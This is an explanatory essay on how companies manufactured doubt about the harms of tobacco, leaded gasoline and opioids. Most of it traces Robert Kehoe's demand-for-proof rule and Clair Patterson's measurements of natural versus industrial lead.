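# Manufactured doubt and industry-funded science in tobacco, lead and opioids, and the question of AI developers' control of evidence

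## How harm is proved and how doubt can be manufactured

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that an interested party deliberately creates or prolongs about a harm. The party is usually a company, and the harm usually comes from something it sells. The company pays for studies, chooses their questions, withholds results, or attacks other people's findings. The makers of three products did this, or something close to it, in the United States over the last hundred years. Refiners began selling gasoline containing tetraethyl lead, a compound that stops engine knock, in 1923, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Researchers had tied cigarettes to lung cancer by 1950, and *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) recounts that cigarette companies founded a joint research committee in 1954. Purdue Pharma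 began selling OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller, in 1996.

The harm from a product that kills within the hour is obvious, but it takes statistics to show that smoking causes lung cancer. The disease appears decades after the first cigarette, most smokers never get it, and some people who never smoked do. A company can use these facts to dispute the link, so it helps to know how researchers settle such a question when nobody is obstructing them.

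### Proving a harm that appears years later

Epidemiologists, who study disease in whole populations, begin by comparing people who use a product with people who don't. In a cohort study, they follow both groups and count the deaths in each. The relative risk is the death rate (or disease rate) among users divided by the rate among non-users. If 54 in every 10,000 smokers die of lung cancer over some period, and 5 in every 10,000 non-smokers do, the relative risk is 10.8. A committee of the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, got this relative risk in 1964 by pooling seven cohort studies, whose individual results ranged from 4.9 to 20.2 (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006, *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*). If smokers had died of lung cancer at the non-smokers' rate, about nine in ten of their lung cancer deaths would not have occurred.

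A study can miss a harm if it compares the wrong groups. The American Tobacco Company ran two studies of tobacco workers, who smoked heavily, and found no excess deaths. But it compared them with the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job, and it had no record of which workers smoked. The committee rejected both studies.

Groups can also differ in a confounder, a third factor that can produce a correlation between a product and a disease without the product causing the disease. For example, people who carry matches get more lung cancer than people who don't because they are more likely to smoke, although matches themselves are harmless to the lungs. Similarly, some inherited trait might make people both crave cigarettes and develop tumours.

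Arithmetic limits how much such a trait can explain. Suppose that 60 percent of smokers and 20 percent of non-smokers carry it, that carriers have ten times the usual cancer risk, and that smoking itself does nothing. The smokers' average risk is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, the non-smokers' is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, and the relative risk is 2.3. The relative risk can never exceed 3, however much the trait raises cancer risk, because the trait is only three times as common among smokers. Even if every smoker carried the trait, about 91 percent of non-smokers would have to lack it to produce a relative risk of 10.8. Epidemiologists call this limit Cornfield's inequality, after the statistician Jerome Cornfield. *The impossible confounder*, a recent paper on vaccines, uses a looser form, in which the number of times more common the trait is in one group, multiplied by the number of times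 it raises the risk, must at least equal the observed relative risk.

Nobody found such a trait. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, wrote that mathematical proof against smoking would never come, but that every attempt to exonerate it had failed so far, and that the longer this continued, the less likely it became that some unknown factor was the main cause. A relative risk of 1.2 is much more open to this sort of objection, since a quite ordinary difference between the groups could account for it.

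Researchers then look at dose and response. If cigarettes cause cancer, people who smoke more should get it more often. Five of the seven cohort studies had enough data to check this, and in those five the risk rose with the amount smoked. To explain that pattern, a confounder would also have to rise with the number of cigarettes smoked.

Harm from small doses is harder to prove. Defenders of a threshold claim that there is a level of exposure below which a substance does no harm. This claim matters a great deal for something like leaded gasoline, which exposed nearly everybody to a little lead. Researchers tend to have their best data at high doses, and a line showing some harm at every dose may fit those data about as well as one showing no harm below a threshold. A threshold is therefore easier to claim than to test, because telling the two lines apart takes very large studies: to detect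 an effect one tenth the size, researchers need roughly a hundred times as many people.

Researchers weigh different kinds of evidence together. The 1964 committee asked whether the association between smoking and lung cancer was strong, consistent across studies, fairly specific to that disease, and coherent with everything else known, and whether smoking came before the disease. Ten studies in which experimenters applied tobacco tars to animals' lungs and windpipes gave negative or unclear results. But at autopsy, pathologists found more abnormal cells in the airways of men who had smoked more, and lung cancer deaths had climbed steeply after cigarette consumption rose around the First World War. Despite the results of those animal experiments, the committee judged that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

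The 1964 report did not conclude that smoking causes bladder cancer, for which the pooled ratio was 1.9 and the dose data were more limited. A second panel also stopped short of that conclusion in 1982. Later research established that smoking does cause bladder cancer. Parascandola and colleagues accept that industry criticism may have made the panels more conservative overall, but they doubt that it explains why the panels reached different conclusions about lung and bladder cancer. The panels required strong evidence, and a real harm with a modest relative risk did not meet their standard for at least eighteen years.

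### Burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who must provide evidence and what happens to the product while the evidence is incomplete. Typically, according to *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, the people who may be harmed must prove that the product is to blame. Under a precautionary rule, those who profit from the product must instead show that it causes no harm.

Either rule will sometimes go wrong. Regulators can restrict a safe product (a false positive) or leave a harmful one on sale (a false negative). An invented example with 100 products shows the trade-off. Research has settled that 5 are harmful and 45 are safe. Of the other 50, 15 are harmful and 35 are safe, but nobody can yet tell which. Each safe product kept off sale counts as a loss of 1.

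| Rule while the evidence is incomplete | Harmful products left on sale | Safe products kept off sale | Total loss if a harmful product on sale costs 1 | Total loss if it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics must prove harm | 15 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| Sellers must prove safety | 0 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The evidence is the same in both rows. Making critics prove harm is the better rule when the two mistakes are equally bad, but the worse one once a missed harm is more than two and a third times as bad as a needless restriction. A regulator could not learn what that ratio should be from more laboratory work on the products.

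Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, note that most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's two volumes on early warnings are false negatives. This suggests that governments miss real hazards more often than they act on false alarms, but the editors were collecting warnings that governments had ignored, so the volumes cannot show how often each mistake occurs.

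In a 1965 lecture, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued that the strength of evidence needed before acting should depend on what is at stake. He asked for "differential standards before we convict", as Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, remind epidemiologists who remember only his checklist for causation. He thought slight evidence might be enough to restrict a morning-sickness drug, and fair evidence enough to replace a suspect oil in a workplace, but he wanted very strong evidence before anyone made people stop smoking cigarettes they liked.

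Phillips and Goodman in effect object to both rows of the table. They argue that banning everything until its seller proves it safe "merely reverses the default" and ignores what people do know. They want regulators to estimate the odds of harm and compare the expected losses. In the example, each open product has a 30 percent chance of being harmful. If a decent study raised one product's chance to 70 percent, regulators ought to treat it differently, even though that is well short of proof. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* also criticizes models that reduce the choice to regulating or not regulating. A real agency can also order a warning label or a lower dose.

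These are good objections to using the table as a guide to policy, but it still works as a description of incentives. Its main omission is time. Where critics must prove harm, the rule that the toxicologist Robert Kehoe defended for leaded gasoline in 1925, sales continue while the question stays open. The seller of one of the 15 harmful products therefore only has to prolong the scientific argument, not win it. Where sellers must prove safety, an open question costs them money, and they are tempted to settle it too early.

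### Manufactured doubt and honest dissent

Bero points out in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that policymakers like consensus and that research always involves uncertainty, so controversy alone is often enough to slow a regulator down. This gives companies a reason to pay for doubt, though not all doubt is suspect.

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) defines manufactured doubt as the deliberate alteration and misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda, often for money. This definition is a little narrow, because a company can also prolong uncertainty without misrepresenting anything, such as by paying for sound research into every other possible cause of a disease. The defining feature is that the company produces or prolongs doubt deliberately. Identifying manufactured doubt therefore requires evidence of intent, which Goldberg and Vandenberg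 admit outsiders cannot always determine. Sometimes documents make the intent clear. Notes of a 1988 meeting of the British tobacco industry, which Bero quotes, describe a Philip Morris plan for teams of scientists around the world to review or carry out work on second-hand smoke "to keep the controversy alive".

Some people who doubt evidence of harm are honest, and they can be as slow to accept it as those with vested interests. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* distinguishes vested interests that oppose precaution from scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept a causal link. A criticism made from a bad motive can also be valid. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed second-hand smoke in the early 1990s, tobacco companies attacked its methods. Some of their criticisms were valid, and the agency revised and improved its report.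 Bero, who describes this case, adds that the volume of industry comments probably also delayed the report.

A demand for more research looks the same whichever kind of critic makes it. Cornfield and five other leading researchers answered that demand in a 1959 review, which Parascandola and colleagues quote. They agreed that the smoking question was still open to further study, but wrote that a doctrine of never assessing the evidence until the last piece was in "would be a novel one for science."

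Goldberg and Vandenberg count the addictiveness of opioids among their examples of manufactured doubt, but it fits only loosely. US law requires a drug company to satisfy a regulator that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, and doctors must then be willing to prescribe it. Doubt about addiction is therefore of little use to the company, which needs doctors to believe that the question is closed. Opioid sellers offered false reassurance by presenting thin evidence that addiction was rare as settled knowledge. They largely used the same means that other industries had used to keep questions open, chiefly favourable studies and friendly experts.

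### Where a seller can act on the evidence

Studies paid for by a seller reach conclusions that favour the seller more often than independent studies do, a pattern researchers call the funding effect. Bero reports no consistent link between industry sponsorship and poor methodological quality, so the bias must also enter in other ways, and sellers have several ways to introduce it. The Union of Concerned Scientists acknowledges in its *Disinformation Playbook* that only a small minority of companies use such practices and that society often benefits from research that companies fund.

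Companies can first influence the evidence by choosing what to study. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 works covering eight industries and found that all eight funded "safe" research, meaning research on topics where no result could hurt the industry. As evidence against cigarettes grew, tobacco companies funded work on hormones and "nervous tension" as causes of cancer. Even if every such paper is accurate, the literature as a whole is still biased in the industry's favor.

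Sponsors can also bias the evidence through selective publication, releasing the studies that suit them and withholding the rest. Drug companies have threatened to sue researchers who tried to publish unfavourable results. Publishing the same result repeatedly can mislead readers too. One trial of the antipsychotic Risperdal appeared in six journals under different authors' names, so a careless reader might count its result six times. These practices also affect later research, because what is published shapes the questions researchers ask and the reviews that combine studies, as Bero told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023).

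A seller can leave other people's studies unchanged and influence how everyone interprets them. Tobacco companies campaigned for a rigorous-sounding standard under which regulators would disregard any relative risk of 2 or less. Legg and colleagues note that the relative risks from second-hand smoke are about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so the standard would have dismissed both, however many studies agreed and however many millions of people breathed the smoke. Some companies ask for whichever evidence is missing, a test by which the 1964 committee could never have concluded that cigarettes cause cancer. When a chemical causes cancer in people but not in animals, they call animal studies essential, and when the animal studies are positive, they insist on human ones.

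Finally, companies can try to influence regulators by advising them or helping to choose their advisers. Two employees of the Lead Industries Association sat on an American standards committee on toxic dusts and gases, and used their seats to campaign for looser limits on lead in workplace air. Such access doesn't always determine the outcome. The Tobacco Institute, the cigarette companies' lobby, could strike any name from the list of candidates for the 1964 committee, as could the medical associations and several government bodies, but the committee still found cigarettes harmful. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the US National Cancer Institute itself asked tobacco representatives to join the group planning a less hazardous cigarette, partly because the institute believed that the companies knew things about the product that it did not.

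## Robert Kehoe's demand for proof and leaded gasoline, 1921–1965

A car engine gets more work from each gallon if the piston compresses the fuel and air more before the spark. With the gasoline sold around 1920, though, high compression made the mixture burn too fast, and the engine knocked. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, had his staff look for an additive to stop this. He described the search in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925). Iodine worked at about 3 percent of the fuel and aniline at about 2 percent, but nobody could supply enough of either. Tetraethyl lead (TEL), which his laboratory first tested in December 1921, worked at about a thirteenth of 1 percent. Treating a gallon would cost a penny, according to Kovarik's *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* (2005).

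Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, trace the first warnings inside the government to October 1922. William Mansfield Clark, a chemist, wrote to the Public Health Service that leaded gasoline might be "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. A division director there advised against an investigation, partly because it might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry for data. That December, Thomas Midgley, who led the General Motors work on tetraethyl lead (TEL), told the Surgeon General that "no actual experimental data has been taken", though he was confident that the average street would hold too little lead to detect. Sales began on 1 February 1923.

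General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. Under the first agreement, of September 1923, the bureau would give no progress reports to the press, and its staff avoided the word "lead" even in letters to one another, in case the letters leaked. In June 1924 the company won the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had just formed to sell the additive, asked for and got the right to approve the manuscripts, which gave it a veto over the bureau's findings. Although the bureau was keeping its progress from the press, a General Motors research director told the American Medical Association before the study was finished that it would show no danger from exhaust.

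### The deaths at the factories

The men who made TEL handled it undiluted. It evaporates easily, passes through the skin and attacks the brain. Workers at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, called the building the House of the Butterflies because poisoned men snatched at insects that weren't there. In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 men in Standard Oil's TEL plant at Bayway, New Jersey, died and 35 others fell severely ill. Men had already died at Deepwater and at the General Motors plant in Dayton, Ohio. Needleman's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998) gives 13 to 15 known deaths for the three plants, while Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19.

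The Bureau of Mines published its preliminary findings the day after the fifth Bayway man died. It had exposed animals to exhaust from leaded gasoline, found no lead poisoning, and judged the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Critics, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate as it would in a street or garage. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel despite the bureau's findings. Ethyl stopped selling it on 5 May 1925, two weeks before the Surgeon General's conference.

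### The conference of 20 May 1925

Surgeon General Hugh Cumming opened the meeting by admitting that no federal law let his service restrict TEL, even if the delegates found it harmful. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and fierce critic of the industry, said the government would already have that power if gasoline were a food. The conference could therefore only recommend a course of action.

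Company speakers began with the factories. DuPont's manager said that one of its plants had made about 1.75 million pounds of TEL since July 1924 without a serious poisoning, though he conceded that men had died when a newer plant started up. Robert Kehoe, a young physiologist from the University of Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired the year before, described his work at Dayton. He said that about 60 men there had shown symptoms and that two had died before he arrived. He had worked out that the men were absorbing TEL as vapour, through the skin, and as dust from the insides of old containers. The plant brought in automatic machinery, strong downward ventilation (the vapour is heavier than air), gas masks and frequent medical examinations. Since the previous August, 18 men had shown symptoms, including the mildest cases, and none had died.

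This work was useful because early TEL poisoning looks nothing like ordinary lead poisoning, and doctors watching for the familiar signs had been missing it until men were gravely ill. Ethyl had also removed another serious danger by withdrawing the small cans of concentrated fluid that garage workers used to pour into customers' tanks.

Keeping the argument on factories also suited the company. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that Kehoe and his employers needed to separate the danger to workers, which good practice could reduce, from the danger to everyone else, which might require a ban. Nobody at the conference defended the factory deaths. Once Ethyl had promised to prevent more of them, its opponents had to base their case on exhaust alone, and no one had yet identified a victim of exhaust. Hamilton thought the public danger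 was greater because it was harder to control. A company can discipline a factory, she said, but "how are you going to control the whole country?"

Henderson estimated how much lead people would inhale on city streets from the amount of carbon monoxide New Yorkers breathed in traffic and the composition of exhaust. He calculated about half a milligram in ten hours on a busy street, if all the lead left the engine. He cited an authority who thought 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning in time. The estimate was reasonable, but it was a calculation about a future in which most cars burned leaded gasoline.

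Kehoe spoke next and, near the end, made the argument historians remember him for. He said the company cared about facts rather than opinions. If anyone showed an actual hazard to the public from handling the fuel or from its exhaust, distribution would stop "from that moment". But he said a material this valuable for saving fuel should not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinion". Later that day Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called TEL an "apparent gift of God" and said that only "proofs of the fact", not fears, could justify stopping the development.

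M. DeM. Touart, medical director of the New York hospital that had treated Bayway survivors, gave the plainest reply. Some of his patients had lead in their stools but no symptoms that an examination could find, so he suspected that other men had been poisoned without anyone noticing. He reversed the terms of the companies' offer, saying that Ethyl gasoline was under suspicion and that the public shouldn't get it until someone had "conclusively shown that it is not poisonous".

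Touart and Henderson had little evidence to set against Kehoe's. Most of the data at the meeting came from the companies or from studies they had paid for. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, saw nothing in the death statistics of large cities that would justify a ban. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that 27 months of sales ought to have produced some poisonings among the public. Rosner and Markowitz found in Hayhurst's letters that he was secretly a consultant to Ethyl, but his argument still needed an answer, which was that lead accumulates slowly. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from a month earlier in which Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded fuel before the public or the government noticed. If he was right,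 27 months without noticeable poisonings would be expected whether or not leaded gasoline was dangerous.

The best animal evidence against leaded gasoline came from Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, whom Ethyl was paying. He kept ten rats above a pan of the evaporating fuel for 22 hours a day, and after a week each rat contained about 4 milligrams of lead. Flinn pointed out that no person stands over a pool of gasoline all day. He wrote privately that he was convinced there was some hazard, and that unprejudiced people ought to study it around garages and filling stations.

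Kehoe acknowledged that his own main experiment had failed. Twice a week he had put leaded gasoline on the shaved bellies of guinea pigs, leaving eleven others untreated as controls. When he killed some from each group in March, the untreated animals held practically as much lead as the treated ones. His staff had housed them all in a room where the company also stored returned TEL cans, and dust from the cans had contaminated them. Henderson said sanitary experts expected exactly this wherever people left lead lying about. Kehoe replied that the dust came from concentrated TEL and had no bearing on the diluted fuel. He was right that the experiment couldn't measure the risk from gasoline, but it did show how easily lead gets into untreated animals.

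### The committee's study and its warning

The conference ended after one day with a resolution asking the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts. They were to use only public money and report by January if possible. Hamilton thought this was great progress because industry would no longer judge the danger of its own poison.

The committee examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, where drivers had been using leaded gasoline longest.

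| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded gasoline, over two years | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded gasoline | 36 |
| Garage and filling station workers handling leaded gasoline | 57 |
| Garage and filling station workers handling unleaded gasoline | 21 |
| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 |

This was a sensible design for a quick answer. The drivers and garage hands who weren't exposed to TEL provided a baseline, and the factory workers showed the effects of serious lead exposure. According to Kovarik, the investigators found some stippling of red blood cells, an early sign of lead's effect, but no weakened muscles or discoloured gums. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided that proper regulations governed its distribution and use.

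Only 134 of the men worked with leaded gasoline, a small number for ruling out harm. If the fuel had been making one in a hundred such men visibly ill, the committee would still have had about a one in four chance of seeing no cases (0.99^134 ≈ 0.26). Examining working men after two years also couldn't reveal anything about children or about twenty years of exposure. The committee's estimate of how much lead the general public would breathe was even weaker. Nobody on the committee had measured the air in a street, and the estimate relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. A 1961 survey found street levels more than a hundred times higher than the estimate, though the test can't account for the whole gap because traffic had grown enormously by then.

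The members knew how limited their study was. One of them, C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, wanted the report to state that the deadline had ruled out anything more extensive. The members warned that if leaded gasoline became widespread, even the slight storage of lead they had seen might eventually poison susceptible people or cause less obvious chronic disease. They therefore thought it necessary to find out whether the fuel was "a menace to the health of the general public after prolonged use". All seven signed a request for Congress to pay for continued investigation under the Surgeon General, and the Public Health Service printed it at the end of the report.

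The committee had in effect proposed a compromise between Kehoe and Touart, under which leaded gasoline would go on sale while disinterested people watched for harm. Ethyl was selling the fuel again by June 1926, and the press widely reported that the experts had cleared it. The publicly funded research never took place. Kehoe explained that since the committee had found no evidence of immediate danger, the extensive studies should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned", under the Public Health Service's supervision. He carried them out himself as Ethyl's medical adviser, and in 1928 he reported no evidence of a hazard.

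### How the Kehoe paradigm works

The rule that a product stays on sale until critics prove an actual hazard is now known as the Kehoe paradigm, or the Kehoe rule. It sounds like ordinary scientific caution, and it isn't obvious at first why it suits sellers so well.

Kehoe started by treating the benefit of TEL as large and certain, since it was already saving fuel, and its harm as remote and unproven. He then sorted the objections into facts and opinions. Everyone in the room accepted as fact that lead is a cumulative poison. But under Kehoe's rule, the claim that spreading thousands of tons of it along city streets would poison people counted as opinion, because it was an inference. He required evidence of an actual hazard. For a slow poison, researchers can observe that only after many people have been breathing it for years, so critics could meet the test only after the damage had begun.

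The promise to withdraw the product made the rule sound fair. But Kehoe didn't say how much evidence would be enough or who would decide, and no law bound Ethyl to keep its word. In practice, the company would judge whether its critics had proved their case. It would also pay for most of the research, and Nriagu observes that anyone who controls most of the information can always find some uncertainty in a study.

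Alan Loeb, on whose work Nriagu draws, pointed out that both outcomes suited the Ethyl Corporation. If leaded gasoline was harmless, the company had been right to sell it. If it was harmful, proving so would take decades, and the company would keep what it had earned in the meantime. "The general public was dealt all the risk," Loeb wrote. His argument assumes that Ethyl did not expect to pay for the damage afterwards, since a company that expected to compensate everyone it had poisoned would have had good reason to find out early whether its product was harmful.

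Touart's alternative also has a weakness. A ban until safety was conclusively proved would have been permanent, because nobody can prove that a substance is harmless when there is always some effect that no one has looked for. Defenders of lead were still making this objection in 1975. Hamilton asked for something more achievable, that the fuel's use not spread until there was "adequate and full information" about it. A government could have set a test of that kind in 1925, for instance by limiting sales to a few cities and measuring lead in the air and in residents' blood over ten years.

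Nriagu thinks this was manufactured doubt. He writes that Kehoe knew his assurance carried no weight and that the later research was designed mainly to generate uncertainty. But he quotes no letter or memo in which Kehoe admits either, and Kehoe may well have believed what he said. The rule protects sales just as effectively when the person applying it is sincere. Cigarette companies later made a similar demand for proof and left a much fuller record of their intentions.

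### Whether there was an alternative

The paradigm depended heavily on the claim that TEL was indispensable, and the evidence of deception is better on this point. In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that, so far as science knew, TEL was the only available material that could stop knock. At the conference Kettering acknowledged that alcohols and aromatic compounds such as benzol (benzene) also stopped it, but said that this could not be done for the great volume of ordinary gasoline.

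Kovarik compared these statements with what the same men wrote elsewhere. His earlier paper, *Charles F. Kettering and the Development of Tetraethyl Lead* (1994), drew on newly released General Motors correspondence. In a 1922 engineering paper, Midgley noted that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce knocking, and that other countries used alcohol extensively as motor fuel. Inside the laboratory he called alcohol "the fuel of the future". A few months after the conference, Howard of Standard Oil wrote to Kettering that benzol blends were "equal or superior" to leaded gasoline in knock rating. His company was already selling one around Baltimore and Washington, where it was too well established for leaded gasoline to replace it.

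Delegates heard very little of this. The *New York World* reported that inventors of rival additives had been scheduled to present them, but the conference decided at the last minute that these were outside its scope. Hamilton told Kettering in a hallway that there were thousands of things better than lead to put in gasoline. Kettering offered her twice her salary to name one. Winslow later recommended to his committee colleagues that the search for less poisonous additives continue intensively, but nobody in government pursued it.

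Kovarik's documents disprove the claim that no alternative existed, but they don't establish whether one would have been as cheap or available on the same scale. Alcohol stops knock when it makes up 10 to 20 percent of the fuel. Americans were burning about 12 billion gallons of gasoline a year, so treating all of it would have taken well over a billion gallons of alcohol. With TEL, each gallon needed only a penny's worth. Benzene, another possible additive, is also poisonous. A candid company could have argued that lead was the cheapest remedy by a wide margin, but delegates would then have had to ask how much extra a safer fuel was worth. In 1923 Midgley had estimated the likely profit from leaded gasoline at about $36 million a year.

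### The Kettering Laboratory

From 1926 nearly everything scientists learned about lead in the general population came from the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which the industry built and equipped. Kehoe was the laboratory's director, a professor at the university and Ethyl's medical director. The university paid him one dollar a year and industry paid the rest of his salary. He acknowledged his influence in a letter to the university's president, writing that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead and that it shaped the views of health officials in America and abroad. Needleman calls Kehoe's control of the data an almost complete monopoly.

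According to Kovarik's summary, Kehoe argued that everyone naturally absorbs some lead, that the body has ways of coping with it, that lead is harmless below a certain threshold, and that the public's exposure was far below it.

The evidence that the body could cope with lead came from balance studies. Volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months, or in some cases years, while the laboratory analysed what they excreted. After a while they generally excreted as much as they took in, and Kehoe concluded that the body reaches an equilibrium. He estimated that people took in an average of about a third of a milligram a day from food and drink, and as little as a twentieth of that amount from air, so exhaust seemed to add little to the lead people had always taken in.

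The balance was real, but it doesn't show that the lead is harmless. Suppose, to simplify, that the body sheds 1 percent of its lead each day. A person who absorbs 0.03 milligrams a day will be in balance when carrying 3 milligrams, and someone who absorbs ten times as much will be in balance at 30. Both excrete as much as they absorb, so no one can tell from a balance study which of them is being damaged.

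Kehoe relied on a threshold for lead in the blood. He told the Senate in 1966 that doctors had not found lead poisoning in infants and very young children whose blood held less than 0.08 milligrams of lead per 100 grams. Kovarik gives that figure for adults and 0.06 milligrams per 100 millilitres for children. Kehoe also estimated, from experiments with people in closed chambers, that air was safe up to about 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. City air in the 1960s held somewhat more than 1 microgram, which seemed to leave a large margin of safety.

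Both limits depended on Kehoe's definition of poisoning as an illness that a doctor could recognise, with symptoms such as colic, palsy or convulsions. If lead dulled a child's mind without causing such an illness, the child would count as unharmed under his method. A threshold for visible illness is useful in a factory, where a doctor can take a man off the job when his blood lead reaches it, but Kehoe treated it as the level below which lead had no effect on anyone.

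Kehoe's evidence that lead is a normal part of the body lacked a suitable comparison group of unexposed people. He first tested men at the Dayton plant who didn't handle TEL and found lead in their blood, but critics objected that these men worked in a contaminated building. He then found lead in people from a village outside Mexico City, well away from the TEL industry, and took this as confirmation. But the villagers cooked in lead-glazed pottery and ate from it. Kehoe had measured lead in the dishes himself, and according to Needleman he dismissed the finding offhandedly.

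His chemicals, instruments and laboratory air also contained lead, which raised every reading, including those for the people he thought unexposed. Other laboratories had the same problem, which went largely unrecognised until the geochemist Clair Patterson built a room clean enough to avoid it. In 1925 Kehoe had found lead in the control animals of his guinea pig experiment, traced it to the cans, and told the conference that the experiment was spoiled. But when he later found lead in his human controls, he concluded that it was normal. He had heard evidence against this at the 1925 conference, where Flinn reported finding no lead in his own unexposed animals and said that normal people carried lead less commonly than some believed.

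There is no sign that Kehoe invented any of these measurements. But one laboratory did nearly all the work, and no rival had the money or motive to repeat it with cleaner equipment, or to test children's learning instead of workers' nerves. The 1926 committee had wanted public money for the research partly to prevent this.

Meanwhile, the exposure the committee had worried about occurred. Nriagu reports that by the early 1950s American manufacturers were using more than 100,000 tons of lead a year to make TEL. By the early 1970s leaded gasoline accounted for over 270,000 tons a year in the United States and 350,000 worldwide. Between 1926 and 1985 American engines burned more than 6 million tons. In January 1959 a Public Health Service committee met to consider letting refiners put a third more TEL in each gallon. To prepare, its members read the transcript of the 1925 conference and the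 1926 report, among other publications.

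## How the defence of leaded gasoline was overturned, 1965–2021

In 1959 the Public Health Service approved the increase without limiting the total amount of TEL that refiners could use. In *Lead Pollution*, an essay from about 1968, Clair Patterson called this remarkable because a decade of atomic tests had just taught the public about environmental poisons. Patterson was a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) with no background in medicine. In the 1950s he had measured lead in meteorites to calculate the Earth's age, about 4.55 billion years. The method works because uranium decays into lead at known rates.

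Patterson's funding came from outside the medical study of lead. In an interview with Caltech, he said that his colleague Harrison Brown persuaded the Atomic Energy Commission to pay by talking about the uranium in ordinary granite. Brown also persuaded a consortium of oil companies that lead in sea-floor sediments might help them find oil, so the oil industry paid for some of the first strong evidence against leaded gasoline.

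### Measuring natural lead

Chemists check for contamination by running their whole procedure without a sample. Any lead they find, called the blank, must have come from the air, the acids or the containers. If the blank is as large as the amount in a real sample, they can learn very little from the measurement. To reduce contamination, Patterson filtered his laboratory's air, purified the water and chemicals, and had his staff wear gowns and masks.

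Tilton (1998), in *Clair Cameron Patterson*, gives a later example of how contamination can hide pollution. A federal fisheries laboratory reported 400 nanograms of lead per gram in fresh albacore tuna and 700 in canned albacore, so canning appeared to nearly double the lead. Patterson and Dorothy Settle found 1,400 in the canned fish but only 0.3 in the fresh, a ratio of more than 4,000. A few hundred nanograms of stray lead from the laboratory make a modest difference to the canned reading but raise the fresh reading about a thousandfold, so unpolluted samples looked almost as leaded as polluted ones.

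Patterson noticed the wider problem while studying the oceans. In 1962 he and Tsaihwa Chow used sediments to estimate how much lead had settled on the sea floor each year in prehistoric times, and calculated that people were now dispersing about eighty times that amount annually. They called the figure provisional because much of the data was poor. Deep water mixes very slowly, so if the extra lead was recent, most of it should still have been near the surface. The following year Patterson and Mitsunobu Tatsumoto found 3 to 10 times more lead in surface water than in deep water, the opposite of the pattern for most elements.

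Researchers could trace lead to its source because the proportions of its isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, vary between ores. Caltech's *Lead*, a summary from October 1965, reports that lead from Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and snow high on Mount Lassen in northern California had identical isotopic compositions, which differed from that of lead in prehistoric sediments off the California coast.

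The natural level of lead in the human body was harder to estimate because industry had contaminated everyone alive. Patterson used barium as a guide. At each step of the food chain, living things take up the calcium they need and leave behind most of the barium, which is similar but useless to them. From rock to people, the ratio of barium to calcium fell about a hundredfold. The ratio of lead to calcium should have fallen by a similar amount, but it was about the same in people as in rocks. He concluded that people carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead.

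These are his main estimates, from the 1965 paper *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*, the Caltech summary and the later essay.

| Measure | Natural (estimated) | Typical American in the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in the whole body | about 2 milligrams | 200 to 400 milligrams |
| Lead in blood | under 0.01 parts per million | 0.25 parts per million |
| Lead in air | 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre | above 1.0 in cities |
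| Lead absorbed daily from food | 1 microgram | 20 micrograms |
| Lead absorbed daily from air | 0.004 micrograms | 10 micrograms in cities |

Kehoe had called the lead levels he found in ordinary people "normal", which suggested that they were both common and harmless. Patterson replaced the word with "typical", for the levels researchers find in people today, and "natural", for the levels people would have without mining and smelting. Kehoe compared typical people with poisoned ones, whose blood held 0.5 to 0.8 parts per million, and saw a margin of safety. Patterson also compared typical people with the natural level. Their lead levels were at least 25 times the natural level and within about a factor of three of poisoning.

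Patterson inferred the natural lead levels, and some of his numbers later changed. He and his colleagues first estimated that lead in Antarctic snow had risen about tenfold since pre-industrial times, but cleaner measurements lowered the estimate to twofold. His estimate of the increase in people turned out to be too low. In 1979 he and two colleagues reported that modern skeletons held 700 to 1,200 times as much lead as 1,600-year-old Peruvian ones, with no difference in barium.

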